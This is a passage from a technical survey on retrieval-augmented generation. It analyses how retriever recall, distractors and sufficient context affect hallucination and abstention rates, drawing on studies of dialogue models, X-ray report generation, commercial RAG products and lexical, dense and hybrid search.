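The answer from memory is true but counts as unsupported. The mixed reply takes the year from memory and the day and month from the sentence about the son. It may be the hardest error to notice, since half of it matches the source. A mixed reply can also be true but unsupported. For example, "Lincoln was 34 when his eldest son was born" combines the son's birth date with Lincoln's own, which comes from memory.

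Repeating the distractor does little harm here, because the reply makes clear that the date is the son's. Repeating a distractor does more harm when it looks like an answer, as the old page with Apple's former address did. If the generator writes that Abraham Lincoln was born in 1843, it has attributed the son's birth year to the father, and the reply is both false and unsupported by the passage.

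*DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) collected real model replies to questions about the video game Minecraft. The system searched a copy of the game's wiki from March 2025, and 300 of the questions concerned features that the wiki covered only later. One question was how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is 4, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond horse armor. Gemma 4 31B declined to answer and pointed out that copper was not on the list. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without any passages, invented the value 8. Qwen3 32B replied that copper horse armor is "not a recognized item in the game" and would provide 0 points, then gave the value for golden horse armor.

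Qwen's reply makes an unsupported claim, although it looks like a refusal. Pages written before an item existed can't show that it doesn't exist now. Thakur and colleagues call this kind of reply premise denial and do not count it as declining to answer.

The selected text may cover only some parts of a question. Mohammadi (2026), in *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, gave two small models reference material for three-part questions on subjects such as visas and university admission. In one case, the material states that a visa applicant must pay a health surcharge and that family members are entitled to the same care as the applicant, but it does not state what the payment covers. A model can easily infer that healthcare is free for the whole family, which mixes the supplied text with an assumption.

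Claude Haiku 4.5 made an unsupported claim about 71% of the parts that the material did not cover, and Llama 3.1 8B did so for 90%. Adding one sentence that told the models to answer only from the material and to say when it fell short reduced these rates to 0% and 6%. The pilot had 30 cases, all written by one person, and a stronger judge model found slightly more unsupported claims with the instruction (2% and 9%), but neither limitation can explain so large a drop. *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026) reports that, for small models, such instructions are less reliable when a passage contains a wrong answer.

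### From recall to unsupported responses

A simple formula connects the selector's recall with the rate of unsupported responses:

U = R·a + (1 − R)·b

- U is the share of all responses that contain unsupported content.
- R is the share of questions for which the selected items contain the needed fact. If one item answers each question, this is recall@k for the items the generator reads.
- a is the share of unsupported responses when the fact is there.
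- b is the share of unsupported responses when it is missing.

The following numbers are illustrative. The weaker selector finds the needed fact for 50% of questions and the stronger one for 80%. This 30-point gap is close to the one between TF-IDF and the trained cross-encoder on hotel FAQ entries. One generator rarely declines to answer, and the other declines more often.

| Generator | a | b | U with R = 50% | U with R = 80% |
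|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eager | 10% | 80% | 45% | 24% |
| Cautious | 5% | 15% | 10% | 7% |

For the eager generator and the weaker selector, U = 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.80 = 0.45. The stronger selector reduces this to 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.80 = 0.24. The same improvement in recall lowers the rate of unsupported responses by 21 percentage points for the eager generator and only 3 for the cautious one.

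Subtracting the two versions of the formula shows why. If a and b stay the same, a gain in recall of ΔR lowers U by

ΔR × (b − a)

This is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 for the eager generator and 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03 for the cautious one. Better recall therefore helps most when the generator behaves very differently without the fact than with it. In this example, a developer with the weaker selector and the eager generator would gain more by replacing the generator (from 45% to 10%) than by replacing the selector (from 45% to 24%).

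Better recall can even raise U. A generator that always declines when the fact is missing has b = 0, so U = R·a. With a = 5%, raising recall from 50% to 80% increases U from 2.5% to 4% because the system answers more questions. Users would still prefer the system with 80% recall, since it answers 30 more questions out of every 100 and its answers are just as reliable.

### Why a and b can change with the selector

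The calculation assumes that a and b stay the same when the selector changes. They may change, because the questions a better selector recovers may differ from the ones it still misses.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the eager generator and the weaker selector are given 100 questions. The selector misses the needed fact for 50 of them, and 40 of these get an unsupported response. The stronger selector finds the fact for 30 of the 50. Suppose that these 30 were easier for the generator to decline and had 21 of the unsupported responses, while the remaining 20 have very misleading distractors and account for the other 19. Suppose also that the recovered evidence is worded so differently from the question that the generator misuses it in 20% of cases instead of 10%. With the stronger selector, there are then 30 unsupported responses: 5 for the 50 questions where the weaker selector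 already found the fact, 6 for the 30 recovered ones and 19 for the rest. The formula with fixed rates predicted 24. The formula still holds for the new system, but a has risen from 10% to about 14% and b from 80% to 95%.

The distractors can also change. Amiraz and colleagues measured how strongly an irrelevant passage p misleads a model on a question q:

DE(q, p) = 1 − P("NO-RESPONSE" | q, p)

The researchers prompted the model to answer from the passage, or to write "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage has no answer. They removed every passage that contained or implied the correct answer, then measured DE, the probability that the model fails to decline.

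Irrelevant passages near the top of the ranking misled the models more than those further down, and stronger retrievers returned irrelevant passages that were more misleading. Adding a cross-encoder reranker raised the average distracting effect (DE) of the irrelevant passages in the top five positions. Amiraz and colleagues explain that a passage the reranker mistakes for a relevant one is also likely to mislead the generator. However, *IRB* (2026) found that on questions with a false premise, obviously unhelpful passages could lead to better answers, since the model ignored them and used its own knowledge.

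Thakur and colleagues' Minecraft questions allow a more direct estimate of b, because the searchable pages never contain the needed fact. They tested 12 models with several selection methods and recorded how often each model admitted it lacked the answer. The average was 59.4% with BM25, 52.2% with a bi-encoder, and 49.8% with a pipeline that combined both searches, rewrote the query and reranked the results. If every other response counts as unsupported, b rises from about 41% with BM25 to 50% with the full pipeline. Few of the differences for individual models were statistically significant, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

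A change of that size would cancel only a small part of the benefit of higher recall. If b for the eager generator rose from 80% to 90% with the stronger selector, U would be 26% instead of 24%, still far below 45%.

The rate a also depends on the selector, because the generator usually reads several items and the others may distract it from the right one. *The Power of Noise* (2024) reports that adding one distracting document alongside the one with the answer reduced accuracy by up to 25%. Two selectors with the same recall can therefore lead to different rates of unsupported content. Experiments that replace one selector with another measure all these effects together.

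### Unsupported content when the fact is there

Even perfect recall would reduce U only to a. This is above zero partly because generators have learned from people who added information of their own.

Dziri, Milton and colleagues (2022), in *On the Origin of Hallucinations in Conversational Models*, audited the human-written replies in Wizard of Wikipedia, Topical-Chat and CMU-DoG, a set of conversations about films. They left out Wizard of Wikipedia replies for which the wizard had not selected a passage, so all the replies they checked there had a knowledge item. Two annotators with training in linguistics compared 200 training replies with the knowledge each writer had used:

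- 19.7% of the replies contained only unsupported content;
- 42.3% mixed supported and unsupported content.

Together these make up 62%. Four crowdworkers then judged 4,000 replies from the same dataset and found unsupported content in 74.4% of them. Agreement was high in both groups, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.89 for the linguists and 0.75 for the crowdworkers. The other two datasets had similar problems.

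In one conversation about time travel, the knowledge item was that such stories often involve changing history. The human replied that their favorite version is in *Harry Potter and the Prisoner of Azkaban*, which "breaks zero logical rules". The reply is good, but nothing in the item supports it.

Dziri and colleagues counted opinions, feelings and personal experiences as unsupported, and these made up about half of the unsupported content in Wizard of Wikipedia. Much of this subjective content is chitchat. Without it, very roughly 30% of replies would still contain unsupported content. The wizards also had instructions not to recite their source.

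A generator trained on these replies learns to do the same, because training rewards it for giving a high probability to the human reply, including the parts that have no basis in the knowledge item. Training on the Harry Potter reply, for example, teaches the model to mention a film that is not in the knowledge item.

Dziri and colleagues trained three models on the data and had the same linguists judge 200 replies from each. The table shows the results for Wizard of Wikipedia.

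| Writer | Some unsupported content | Supported, but a poor fit for the conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Humans | 62.0% | 8.5% |
| GPT-2 | 81.2% | 3.6% |
| DoHA, built on BART | 68.5% | 7.1% |
| CTRL, GPT-2 trained to stay close to the source | 36.0% | 42.0% |

GPT-2's responses contained more unsupported content than the human responses it was trained on. When a user asked for its opinion of cinematography, its response included the claim that it had practised photography for over 15 years. CTRL was more faithful, largely because it copied its source. Its answer to the same question repeated almost the whole encyclopedia definition of cinematography.

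These rates estimate a, since the models received the knowledge behind the human reply. With a at 81%, better selection could lower U very little. Raising recall from 50% to 80% would lower it by 0.3 × (1 − 0.81), or about 6 percentage points, even if every response without the right item were unsupported.

Current models are much more faithful than GPT-2, but they still add unsupported claims. In Mohammadi's pilot, both models added them to about a quarter of the parts that the material did cover. When the models were told to use only the material, the stronger judge still found such claims in 17% and 19% of those parts. Most of these claims overstated the material. For example, a model answered with a flat "No" when, according to the material, many job sites prohibit bots. Mohammadi and the judge models often disagreed about these cases, so the exact rates are uncertain.

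### Judging whether the context is sufficient

To estimate a and b for a real system, researchers must first decide whether the selected text contains enough to answer the question. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines this without an answer key. The retrieved text C is sufficient context for a question Q if some answer A′ is a plausible answer to Q given the information in C.

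A passage can be relevant to a question without containing enough information to answer it. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025), a summary of the same research, gives the example of a question that asks which famous laboratory had the room 404 that gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. A passage explaining that a 404 error can result from a mistyped address is highly relevant but insufficient, while one that places room 404 at CERN is sufficient. A passage can be sufficient even if it is false. Robert Cailliau, who helped develop the web at CERN, has called the story of room 404 a myth.

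The context must also settle any ambiguity. "Ali lives in Paris" is not sufficient to answer which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The context becomes sufficient if it adds that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille. The reader may combine facts from the context but may not assume missing ones. For example, a context that says only that Bob's mother was born in New York is not sufficient to answer where Bob was born.

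Joren and colleagues had people label 115 question-and-context pairs by this definition and tested whether a language model could do the same. They prompted the model to write out the steps needed to answer the question, check each one against the text, and then output 1 or 0. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in its prompt, matched the human labels in 93% of cases. Checking whether the text contained the correct answer matched them in 81%, but that method needs an answer key, so it can't run in a live system.

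The researchers then labelled three question-answering datasets automatically. In Musique, whose questions require two to four linked facts, 55.4% of the questions had insufficient context, even though the dataset supplies 20 text snippets per question. In FreshQA, where people chose the web pages by hand, about 23% of the questions lacked sufficient context.

### Errors with and without sufficient context

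The clearest results come from the 115 human-labelled pairs. Of these, 63 had sufficient context and 52 did not.

| Model | Sufficient: wrong | Sufficient: declined | Insufficient: wrong | Insufficient: declined | Insufficient: correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14.3% | 1.6% | 40.4% | 50.0% | 9.6% |
| GPT-4o | 12.7% | 4.8% | 15.4% | 61.5% | 23.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3.2% | 11.1% | 36.5% | 53.8% | 9.6% |
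| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17.5% | 4.8% | 19.2% | 73.1% | 7.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 25.4% | 3.2% | 34.6% | 55.8% | 9.6% |

All five models gave more wrong answers when the context was insufficient. The increase was 33 percentage points for Claude but less than 3 for GPT-4o. One question is worth about two points, so small differences in the table mean little.

Joren and colleagues use "hallucinate" to mean giving a wrong answer. Correct answers given without sufficient context are also unsupported, so b is the sum of the last column and the wrong answers. It is 38.5% for GPT-4o, more than twice that model's error rate, and 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

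Correct answers were much more common on the larger datasets, where the leading models correctly answered 35% to 62% of the questions with insufficient context. Often the model had learned the answer in training. Some questions were easy to guess, such as yes-or-no questions, and sometimes the model combined part of the answer from the text with part it had learned in training. One question was who first voiced the character whose series includes the game *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The text states that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse, but the model has to infer that the game belongs to the Mickey Mouse series.

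Adding retrieved text made the models less likely to decline. Without it, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions and Gemini 1.5 Pro declined all of them. With it, Claude declined 52% and Gemini 18.6%. GPT-4o's rate changed little, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Part of this drop is desirable, since the models could now answer many of the questions from the text. Gemini's 100% rate comes from FreshQA, where answers change over time, so declining without a source is often sensible.

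The model may also stop declining to answer when the text is no help. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma gave wrong answers to 10.2% of questions without any context and to 66.1% when the context was insufficient. However, the first figure covers the whole dataset, while the second covers only the questions for which retrieval did not return enough information, which are probably harder. Another small model, Mistral 7B, was compared on the same questions with and without retrieval, and it did better with it. On HotpotQA, a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, its wrong answers fell from 60.4% to 44.2% when it received retrieved text, although some of that text was insufficient.

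Thakur and colleagues found that retrieval had the opposite effect on how often models decline to answer. On the Minecraft questions that nothing in the collection could answer, retrieval raised the average rate of admitting a gap from 17.1% to 56.4%. The increase was statistically significant for 38 of the 40 combinations of model and settings. The two studies are compatible, because Joren and colleagues counted refusals over all questions and Thakur and colleagues only over unanswerable ones. The kind of distractor probably matters too, since a page that lists four kinds of horse armor makes it fairly easy to see that the fifth is missing.

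The effect weakened when the models could request up to two further searches, and the average fell to 46.4%. For example, GPT-OSS 120B first declined to answer a question about an unfamiliar creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching again, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes.

Models also differed widely in how they handled the same missing information. With a single search, Gemini 2.5 Flash's responses acknowledged the gap on 87.7% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 13.0% for Qwen3-Next, so b is about 12% for Gemini and 87% for Qwen. Larger or newer models did not reliably do better.

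### Selective answering

A system could refuse to answer whenever the context is insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers that models give in those cases. Joren and colleagues instead combined the sufficiency label with the model's own confidence. A logistic regression estimates the probability that an answer is wrong:

P(wrong) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β₀ + β₁c + β₂s))

Here c is the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, and s is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not. The weights β come from questions with known answers. The system answers only if the estimated risk is below a threshold the developer sets.

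For the open models, the researchers obtained c by sampling 20 answers to each question and asking the model five times whether an answer was correct. This would have cost too much with the commercial models, so they asked those models for their two most likely answers and a probability for each. They obtained s from a model smaller than Gemini 1.5 Pro.

To illustrate the trade-off, suppose 60 of 100 questions have sufficient context, and the model would answer 51 of them correctly. It would also answer 20 of the 40 questions without sufficient context correctly.

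| Rule | Questions answered | Correct | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 100 | 71 | 71% |
| Decline if the context is insufficient | 60 | 51 | 85% |
| Also answer the 20 most confident of the other 40 | 80 | 66 | 82.5% |

If 15 of those 20 confident answers are correct, as assumed in the third row, the system answers 20 more questions and its accuracy falls by 2.5 points.

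Joren and colleagues compared their method, which adds a sufficiency label to confidence, with one that used confidence alone. Adding the label raised accuracy by 2% to 10% in many cases when both methods answered the same share of questions. The largest gain was for Gemma on HotpotQA, when the system answered only the questions it was most sure of. There was no gain for Gemma on Musique, where the model got only 18.4% of questions right and the label had a weight of zero in the regression.

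The method reduces wrong answers, but correct answers can still be unsupported. In the example, nothing in the retrieved text supports the 15 correct answers in the third row. A company that needs to trace every statement to a document would prefer the second rule.

Training a model to decline was less successful. The researchers replaced 20% of the answers in Mistral 7B's training examples with "I don't know", choosing questions with insufficient context. After training, the model declined 2.2% of questions on Musique, down from 11.8%, and answered 74.8% incorrectly, up from 59.4%.

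### Other patients' findings in X-ray reports

Distractors can do harm even when the generator has the evidence it needs. Idoko, Olabisi and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Hurts*, tested this with 100 chest X-ray studies. A vision-language model, LLaVA-1.5, wrote a report on each image under three conditions:

1. It saw only the image.
2. It also received the reports of the three most similar studies from a pool of 400, all from other patients.
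3. It received three deliberately mismatched reports instead.

An automatic labeller then looked for 14 medical conditions in each generated report and in the radiologist's report on the same image. A condition counted as a hallucination if it appeared only in the generated report.

| Condition | Reports with a hallucination | Clinical F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Image only | 32% | 0.201 |
| Similar reports | 80% | 0.402 |
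| Mismatched reports | 98% | 0.043 |

Retrieving similar reports doubled the model's clinical F1, which measures agreement with the radiologist's findings, but also made hallucinations far more common. The model mentioned more of the conditions the patient had, along with many that were absent. An evaluation based on F1 alone would have missed the increase in hallucinations.

Most of the added findings came from the retrieved text. When the model was given similar reports, 76% of the reports it generated contained a hallucinated condition that also appeared in the retrieved ones. To see how often this would happen by chance, Idoko and colleagues compared the image-only reports with the retrieved reports, which the model had not seen when it wrote them, and found an overlap of 18%.

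In 95% of cases with similar reports, the model also copied at least eight consecutive words from a retrieved report that were absent from the radiologist's. One copied phrase, "right breast is absent", described a different patient. This is the same error as giving the son's birthday as Lincoln's, because the source supports the statement only about someone else.

The selector caused much of the problem. For 24 of the 28 images with none of the 14 conditions, it retrieved at least one report with a condition, probably because image similarity depends more on anatomy and camera position than on disease. The similarity score also didn't predict hallucinations from retrieved text, which were about as common for the closest matches (84%) as for the most distant (80%).

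The percentages may not apply to clinical systems, because LLaVA-1.5 is an older general-purpose model that missed most of the radiologists' findings in every test condition, and a larger pool would contain better matches. The radiologist's report is also an imperfect standard because it can omit a minor condition visible in the image. These limitations don't explain a rise from 32% to 80% on the same images.

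### Three commercial systems

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three commercial question-answering products, one each from OpenAI, Google and CustomGPT.ai. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, so they have a commercial interest in the result, which they disclose. They have also released their logs.

The researchers gave each product the same 1,000 documents, one for each of 1,000 factual questions, and asked every question three times. When they checked the documents, they found that 18 did not contain the answer. They kept those 18 questions, which they call canaries, to test what each product does when its documents lack the answer. They count any answer to a canary as a violation, even a correct one.

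| Product | Accuracy when answering | All questions declined | Canaries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 3.3% | 22.2% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 0.2% | 98.1% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 11.1% | 16.7% |

The products were almost equally accurate when they answered, but they behaved very differently when they found little evidence. CustomGPT.ai usually declined to answer when its search returned no sources. Gemini almost always answered, and 33 of its 53 answers to canary questions, which the documents could not answer, were correct. Those correct answers must have come from the model's memory or from guessing. The model's memory would rarely contain the right answer to a question about a company's private records, so answering without sources would probably lead to more invented facts there, though the study did not test this.

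The commercial interest does not seem to explain the main contrast. Google's and OpenAI's products received instructions on how to decline, while CustomGPT.ai's did not, which should have put it at a disadvantage. CustomGPT.ai's product also came last of the three on the study's overall score, which gives 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for declining and −4 for a wrong answer or any answer to a canary. With only 18 canaries, the difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI could easily be chance, but the gap between those two and Gemini is much too large for that.

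The rule for thin evidence had little effect on the number of unsupported answers in this test, because the documents covered 98.2% of the questions. If the selector found every available answer, the missing facts would add 0.018 × 98.1%, or about 1.8 percentage points, to U for Gemini and 0.3 points for CustomGPT.ai. If recall were 70% and the generators treated missed facts the same way, the missed facts would add about 29 points for Gemini and 5 for CustomGPT.ai.

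## Experiments that change the selection and measure unsupported content

Researchers can measure how much a better selector reduces hallucination by keeping the generator fixed, changing the selector and counting the unsupported responses. Few studies do exactly this. Some change more than the selector, and others measure accuracy or word overlap instead of support.

### GPT-2 with better and worse evidence

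In 2021, Santhanam and colleagues trained GPT-2 models of four sizes on Wizard of Wikipedia. For each reply, a model received one knowledge item from one of three sources:

- the gold sentence;
- the sentence nearest to the conversation in a vector search over the 5 million Wikipedia articles behind the dataset;
- the top passage from Dense Passage Retriever (DPR), an off-the-shelf bi-encoder trained on question answering, which searched 21 million Wikipedia passages.

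Crowdworkers first removed replies that did not suit the conversation or contained nothing to check. Three of them then judged, by majority vote, whether each remaining reply contained made-up information that was in neither the conversation nor the knowledge item. The table shows the share of replies with made-up information for GPT-2 XL, the largest model, under three methods of choosing words. Beam search looks for the most probable reply, nucleus sampling draws each word at random from the likely ones, and delayed beam search samples a few words before switching to beam search.

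| Method | Gold sentence | Nearest neighbour | DPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 8.0% | 22.7% | 35.1% |
| Nucleus sampling | 3.2% | 28.0% | 27.0% |
| Delayed beam search | 8.0% | 22.0% | 18.2% |

GPT-2 XL produced much less unsupported content when it was given the gold sentence. Averaged over all four model sizes and three methods, the rates were about 13% with the gold sentence, 24% with the nearest neighbour and 30% with DPR. Dziri and colleagues found unsupported content in 81% of GPT-2's replies when it was given the right knowledge, but they counted opinions, which Santhanam and colleagues had mostly filtered out.

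The difference between the two search methods is much less certain. Each cell covers about 52 replies, so a single reply shifts the rate by about two percentage points, and the gap between 22.7% and 35.1% could be due to chance. Agreement among the crowdworkers was also poor, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.21. Three in-house annotators later reached 0.86 on the same question, but only for replies based on gold sentences.

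DPR also had a harder task because it searched a different collection, returned a whole passage instead of a sentence and used only the last turn, while the nearest-neighbour search used an average of all the turns. The experiment shows that poor evidence leads to more unsupported content, but not which kind of selector is better, because it didn't include a lexical one.

### TF-IDF and a trained retriever on all of Wikipedia

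Shuster, Poff and colleagues (2021), in *Retrieval Augmentation Reduces Hallucination in Conversation*, did include a lexical selector. Their systems also learned from Wizard of Wikipedia but had to search 21 million Wikipedia passages of 100 words each. In one design, called RAG-Token, the retriever and the generator learn together by raising the probability of the human reply:

p(y | x) = Π_l Σ_z p(z | x) × p(y_l | x, z, y_<l)

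Here x is the conversation, z is a retrieved passage, y_l is the l-th token of the reply, and y_<l is the sequence of tokens before it. The retriever supplies p(z | x), so it learns from the human reply, much like the selector in PLATO-KAG. Training updates only the conversation encoder and leaves the stored passage vectors unchanged.

This training raised DPR's recall@1 from 5.8% to 28.1% on familiar topics and from 4.9% to 25.7% on new ones. Recall@5 on familiar topics rose from 13.8% to 36.8%. These gains come from training a bi-encoder for conversation. Shuster and colleagues report no recall for TF-IDF, so these results don't show the gap between lexical and trained selection.

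They compared TF-IDF with the trained retriever by Knowledge F1, the word overlap between a reply and the gold item:

Knowledge F1 = 2s / (|r| + |g|)

where s is the number of shared words, |r| is the length of the reply and |g| is the length of the gold item. A 12-word reply that shares six words with an 18-word gold sentence scores 12/30, or 40 on a scale of 0 to 100. All the systems in the table used the same type of generator, BART, and read five passages.

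| Selector | Familiar topics | New topics |
|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 23.0 | 21.6 |
| TF-IDF, reranked by DPR | 23.1 | 20.2 |
| Trained DPR | 26.0 | 22.7 |
| Trained DPR with a reranker | 26.5 | 24.4 |

On familiar topics, BART scored 17.7 without knowledge and 61.2 with the gold sentence, so the trained retriever's lead of 3.0 points closes only a small part of the remaining gap. Reranking TF-IDF's results with DPR hardly helped, probably because the gold passage was often missing from TF-IDF's list.

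Training the retriever made a larger difference in Fusion-in-Decoder (FiD), where the generator reads all the passages together. Replacing off-the-shelf DPR with the version trained through RAG raised Knowledge F1 from 22.5 to 30.0 on familiar topics and from 20.5 to 27.5 on new ones. The generator's design and the number of passages stayed the same, so the gain probably came from better passages.

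### Human ratings

Researchers from the same laboratory rated 100 replies from each of nine systems, all on new topics. They checked whether any part of a reply was factually incorrect, not whether the passages supported it. The table shows six of the systems. FiD-RAG is Fusion-in-Decoder with the trained retriever.

| System | Passages read | Replies with a factual error |
|---|---|---|
| BART without retrieval | 0 | 68.2% |
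| RAG-Token | 5 | 17.0% |
| RAG-Token | 25 | 21.5% |
| RAG-Token with a reranker | 5 | 20.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 5 | 7.9% |
| FiD-RAG | 25 | 19.8% |

Retrieval clearly reduced factual errors. In a chat about the footballer Thierry Henry, BART without retrieval wrote that he was born in 1931 and played for England's youth teams. With retrieval, it gave his correct birth year, 1977, and described him as French.

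Nobody rated the TF-IDF system, so its effect on hallucination has to be inferred from Knowledge F1. Shuster and colleagues report a correlation of −0.95 between Knowledge F1 and the rated error rate, but much of that correlation comes from the system without retrieval, which has a very low Knowledge F1 and a very high error rate. Among the other eight systems, the correlation is roughly −0.7 to −0.8, using Knowledge F1 from the validation set.

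Knowledge F1 also counts only one item as correct. If the wizard chose the sentence about Eric Clapton, a faithful reply about Buddy Guy scores as badly as an invented one. A reply that copies the gold sentence but changes a birth year would score very well. The three-point lead over TF-IDF is therefore only weak evidence that the trained retriever reduced hallucinations.

Among the rated systems, the two versions of RAG-Token that read five passages differ mainly in selection. Adding a reranker raised recall@1 from 25.7% to 26.9% and also raised Knowledge F1, but the error rate rose from 17.0% to 20.9%. With 100 replies per system, that increase could easily be chance, and such a small gain in recall could not have prevented many errors.

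### When more passages make the reply worse

A system can also raise recall by passing more passages to the generator. Shuster and colleagues varied the number of passages when generating replies and measured Knowledge F1 on familiar topics. Their third system, RAG-Sequence, computes the probability of a whole reply from each passage separately, then combines these probabilities.

| Passages | FiD-RAG | RAG-Token | RAG-Sequence |
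|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.5 | 27.6 | 27.4 |
| 5 | 27.7 | 26.0 | 27.9 |
| 25 | 21.2 | 24.5 | 27.8 |
| 50 | 18.0 | 23.9 | 27.8 |

With 100 passages, FiD-RAG scored 15.9, below the 17.7 that BART reached without knowledge. Recall cannot have fallen, because the longer list contains every passage in the shorter one. RAG-Sequence's score stayed level, which suggests that FiD-RAG's fell because it mixed facts from different passages within one reply. In human ratings, FiD-RAG's error rate also rose from 7.9% to 19.8% when it read 25 passages instead of five.

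These generators date from 2021 and were trained on far fewer than 100 passages at a time. Current models handle long inputs much better, so the effect may not be the same size in them.

### Simulated selectors

Li and Ouyang tested how irrelevant text affects three later models. They drew sentences at random instead of running real selectors, keeping each gold sentence with probability p_gold and each distractor with probability p_noise. For a question with two gold sentences and 30 distractors, p_gold = 0.5 and p_noise = 0.1 would give the generator one gold sentence and three distractors on average, for a recall of about 50% and a precision of about 25%. They ran hundreds of combinations of the two probabilities on 500 HotpotQA questions and 100 Wizard of Wikipedia conversations.

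The table shows the word overlap between the generated and correct answers on HotpotQA, on a scale of 0 to 1. The "All candidates" setting has perfect recall but only 6.5% precision.

| Generator | No knowledge | All candidates | Gold only |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.437 | 0.780 | 0.828 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.298 | 0.545 | 0.671 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.260 | 0.151 | 0.627 |

Removing every distractor raised GPT-4o-mini's score by less than 0.05 and Mistral's by almost 0.48. With all the candidates, Mistral did worse than with no text at all, even though the text always contained the needed facts. Recall was the best single predictor of answer quality for the two stronger models. For Mistral, the best predictor was recall on Wizard of Wikipedia, but on HotpotQA it was a score that combines precision and recall.

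Higher precision could even make answers worse when recall was low. This happened with all three models on Wizard of Wikipedia, where a "distractor" often contains something useful. Li and Ouyang tested whether useful distractors could explain the result by relabelling one gold sentence per HotpotQA question as a distractor. A selector that was perfect according to the new labels then led to worse answers than no selection, because it discarded a sentence the generator needed.

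Random sampling probably misleads the model less than a real selector would, because a selector's mistakes tend to be the most misleading sentences in the collection. The study measured answer quality, so a low score could mean that the model invented an answer, worded a correct one differently or declined to answer. It shows that recall matters for good answers, but not how much unsupported content better recall would prevent.

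### Hallucination rates for lexical, dense and hybrid search

Mala, Gezici and Giannotti (2025), in *Hybrid Retrieval for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Language Models*, compared hallucination rates when Llama 3 8B was given the top three passages from BM25, a dense retriever (also called a bi-encoder) or a hybrid of the two. They instructed the model to say so when the passages did not contain enough information.

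The hybrid first adds up to two synonyms for each query word, such as "automobile" and "vehicle" for "car". It then runs both searches and scores each passage by its two ranks:

score(d) = w_S / (ε + r_S(d)) + w_D / (ε + r_D(d))

Here r_S and r_D are the passage's ranks in the BM25 and dense results, and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. The weights w_S and w_D add up to 1, and BM25 gets more weight when the query words are rare. Suppose the weights are 0.6 for BM25 and 0.4 for the dense retriever, and ε is small enough to ignore. A passage ranked first by BM25 and third by the dense retriever scores 0.6 + 0.4/3 ≈ 0.73. A passage ranked second by BM25 and first by the dense retriever scores 0.6/2 + 0.4 = 0.70. A passage missing from one list gets no points from that list.

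On 13,867 questions, the mean average precision, which is higher when relevant passages rank near the top, was 0.724 for BM25, 0.768 for the dense retriever and 0.897 for the hybrid. One person labelled the answers to 300 questions, 50 from each of six datasets. An answer counted as a hallucination if it was false or unsupported by the passages. The table gives the averages over the six datasets.

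| Selector | Correct | Hallucinated | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 42% | 21% | 37% |
| Dense | 49% | 29% | 22% |
| Hybrid | 80% | 9% | 10% |

The dense retriever ranked passages better than BM25 and led to more correct answers, but also to more hallucinations, because the model declined to answer less often. For example, on FinanceBench, a set of questions about company filings, the model declined to answer 84% of questions with BM25 and 50% with the dense retriever. Correct answers rose from 8% to 26%, and hallucinations rose from 8% to 24%.

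The problem was different on CovidQA. Hallucinations rose from 20% with BM25 to 58% with the dense retriever, while correct answers fell from 30% to 14%, so the dense retriever probably found worse passages. On the other four datasets, hallucination rates averaged 25% with BM25 and 23% with the dense retriever. The dense retriever's higher overall rate therefore comes from only two datasets, and it may have been poorly suited to one of them, CovidQA.

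The hybrid hallucinated least on five of the six datasets, and on two of those it did so in only 4% of answers. On CovidQA, it hallucinated in 22% of answers, slightly more than BM25's 20%, but it answered many more questions correctly. Only the hybrid used synonyms, so combining the two searches may not explain the whole gain.

The reported figures also contain small errors. For example, one rate is given as 58.02%, but a rate based on whole answers to 50 questions must be a multiple of 2%. These errors matter little given the large gap between the hybrid and the other two, but the exact rates remain uncertain because the experiment used a single annotator and one small generator.

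### Search agents with BM25 or a trained retriever

Stronger generators can search repeatedly, which might make up for a weak retriever. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this in *BrowseComp-Plus*, using the benchmark that Hsu and colleagues later used with GPT-5.5. The benchmark has 830 difficult questions and a fixed collection of 100,195 web documents. Each question has about six human-checked evidence documents and about 76 documents on related subjects that do not count as evidence.

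Each agent was a language model that decided what to search for and when to stop. It searched with either BM25 or Qwen3-Embedding-8B, a large bi-encoder, and every search returned the first 512 tokens of five documents. The table shows how the results changed when the bi-encoder replaced BM25. Evidence recall covers all of an agent's searches, and citation precision is the share of cited documents that people had labelled as evidence.

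| Agent | Accuracy | Evidence recall | Citation precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% → 70.1% | 61.7% → 79.0% | 71.8% → 83.4% |
| o3 | 49.3% → 63.5% | 56.6% → 73.2% | 86.7% → 91.8% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% → 35.4% | 16.4% → 36.9% | 37.0% → 58.5% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% → 36.1% | 23.0% → 50.8% | 35.1% → 58.9% |

For these four models, each additional percentage point of evidence recall came with 0.7 to 1.0 more points of accuracy. The agents ran more searches with BM25, the weaker retriever, but the extra searches did not make up for its weakness. When GPT-4.1 received all the evidence documents directly, its accuracy rose to 93.5%. People checked the remaining 6.5% of questions and found that the documents did contain the answers. Most of this model's wrong answers when it had to search therefore occurred because its searches missed evidence.

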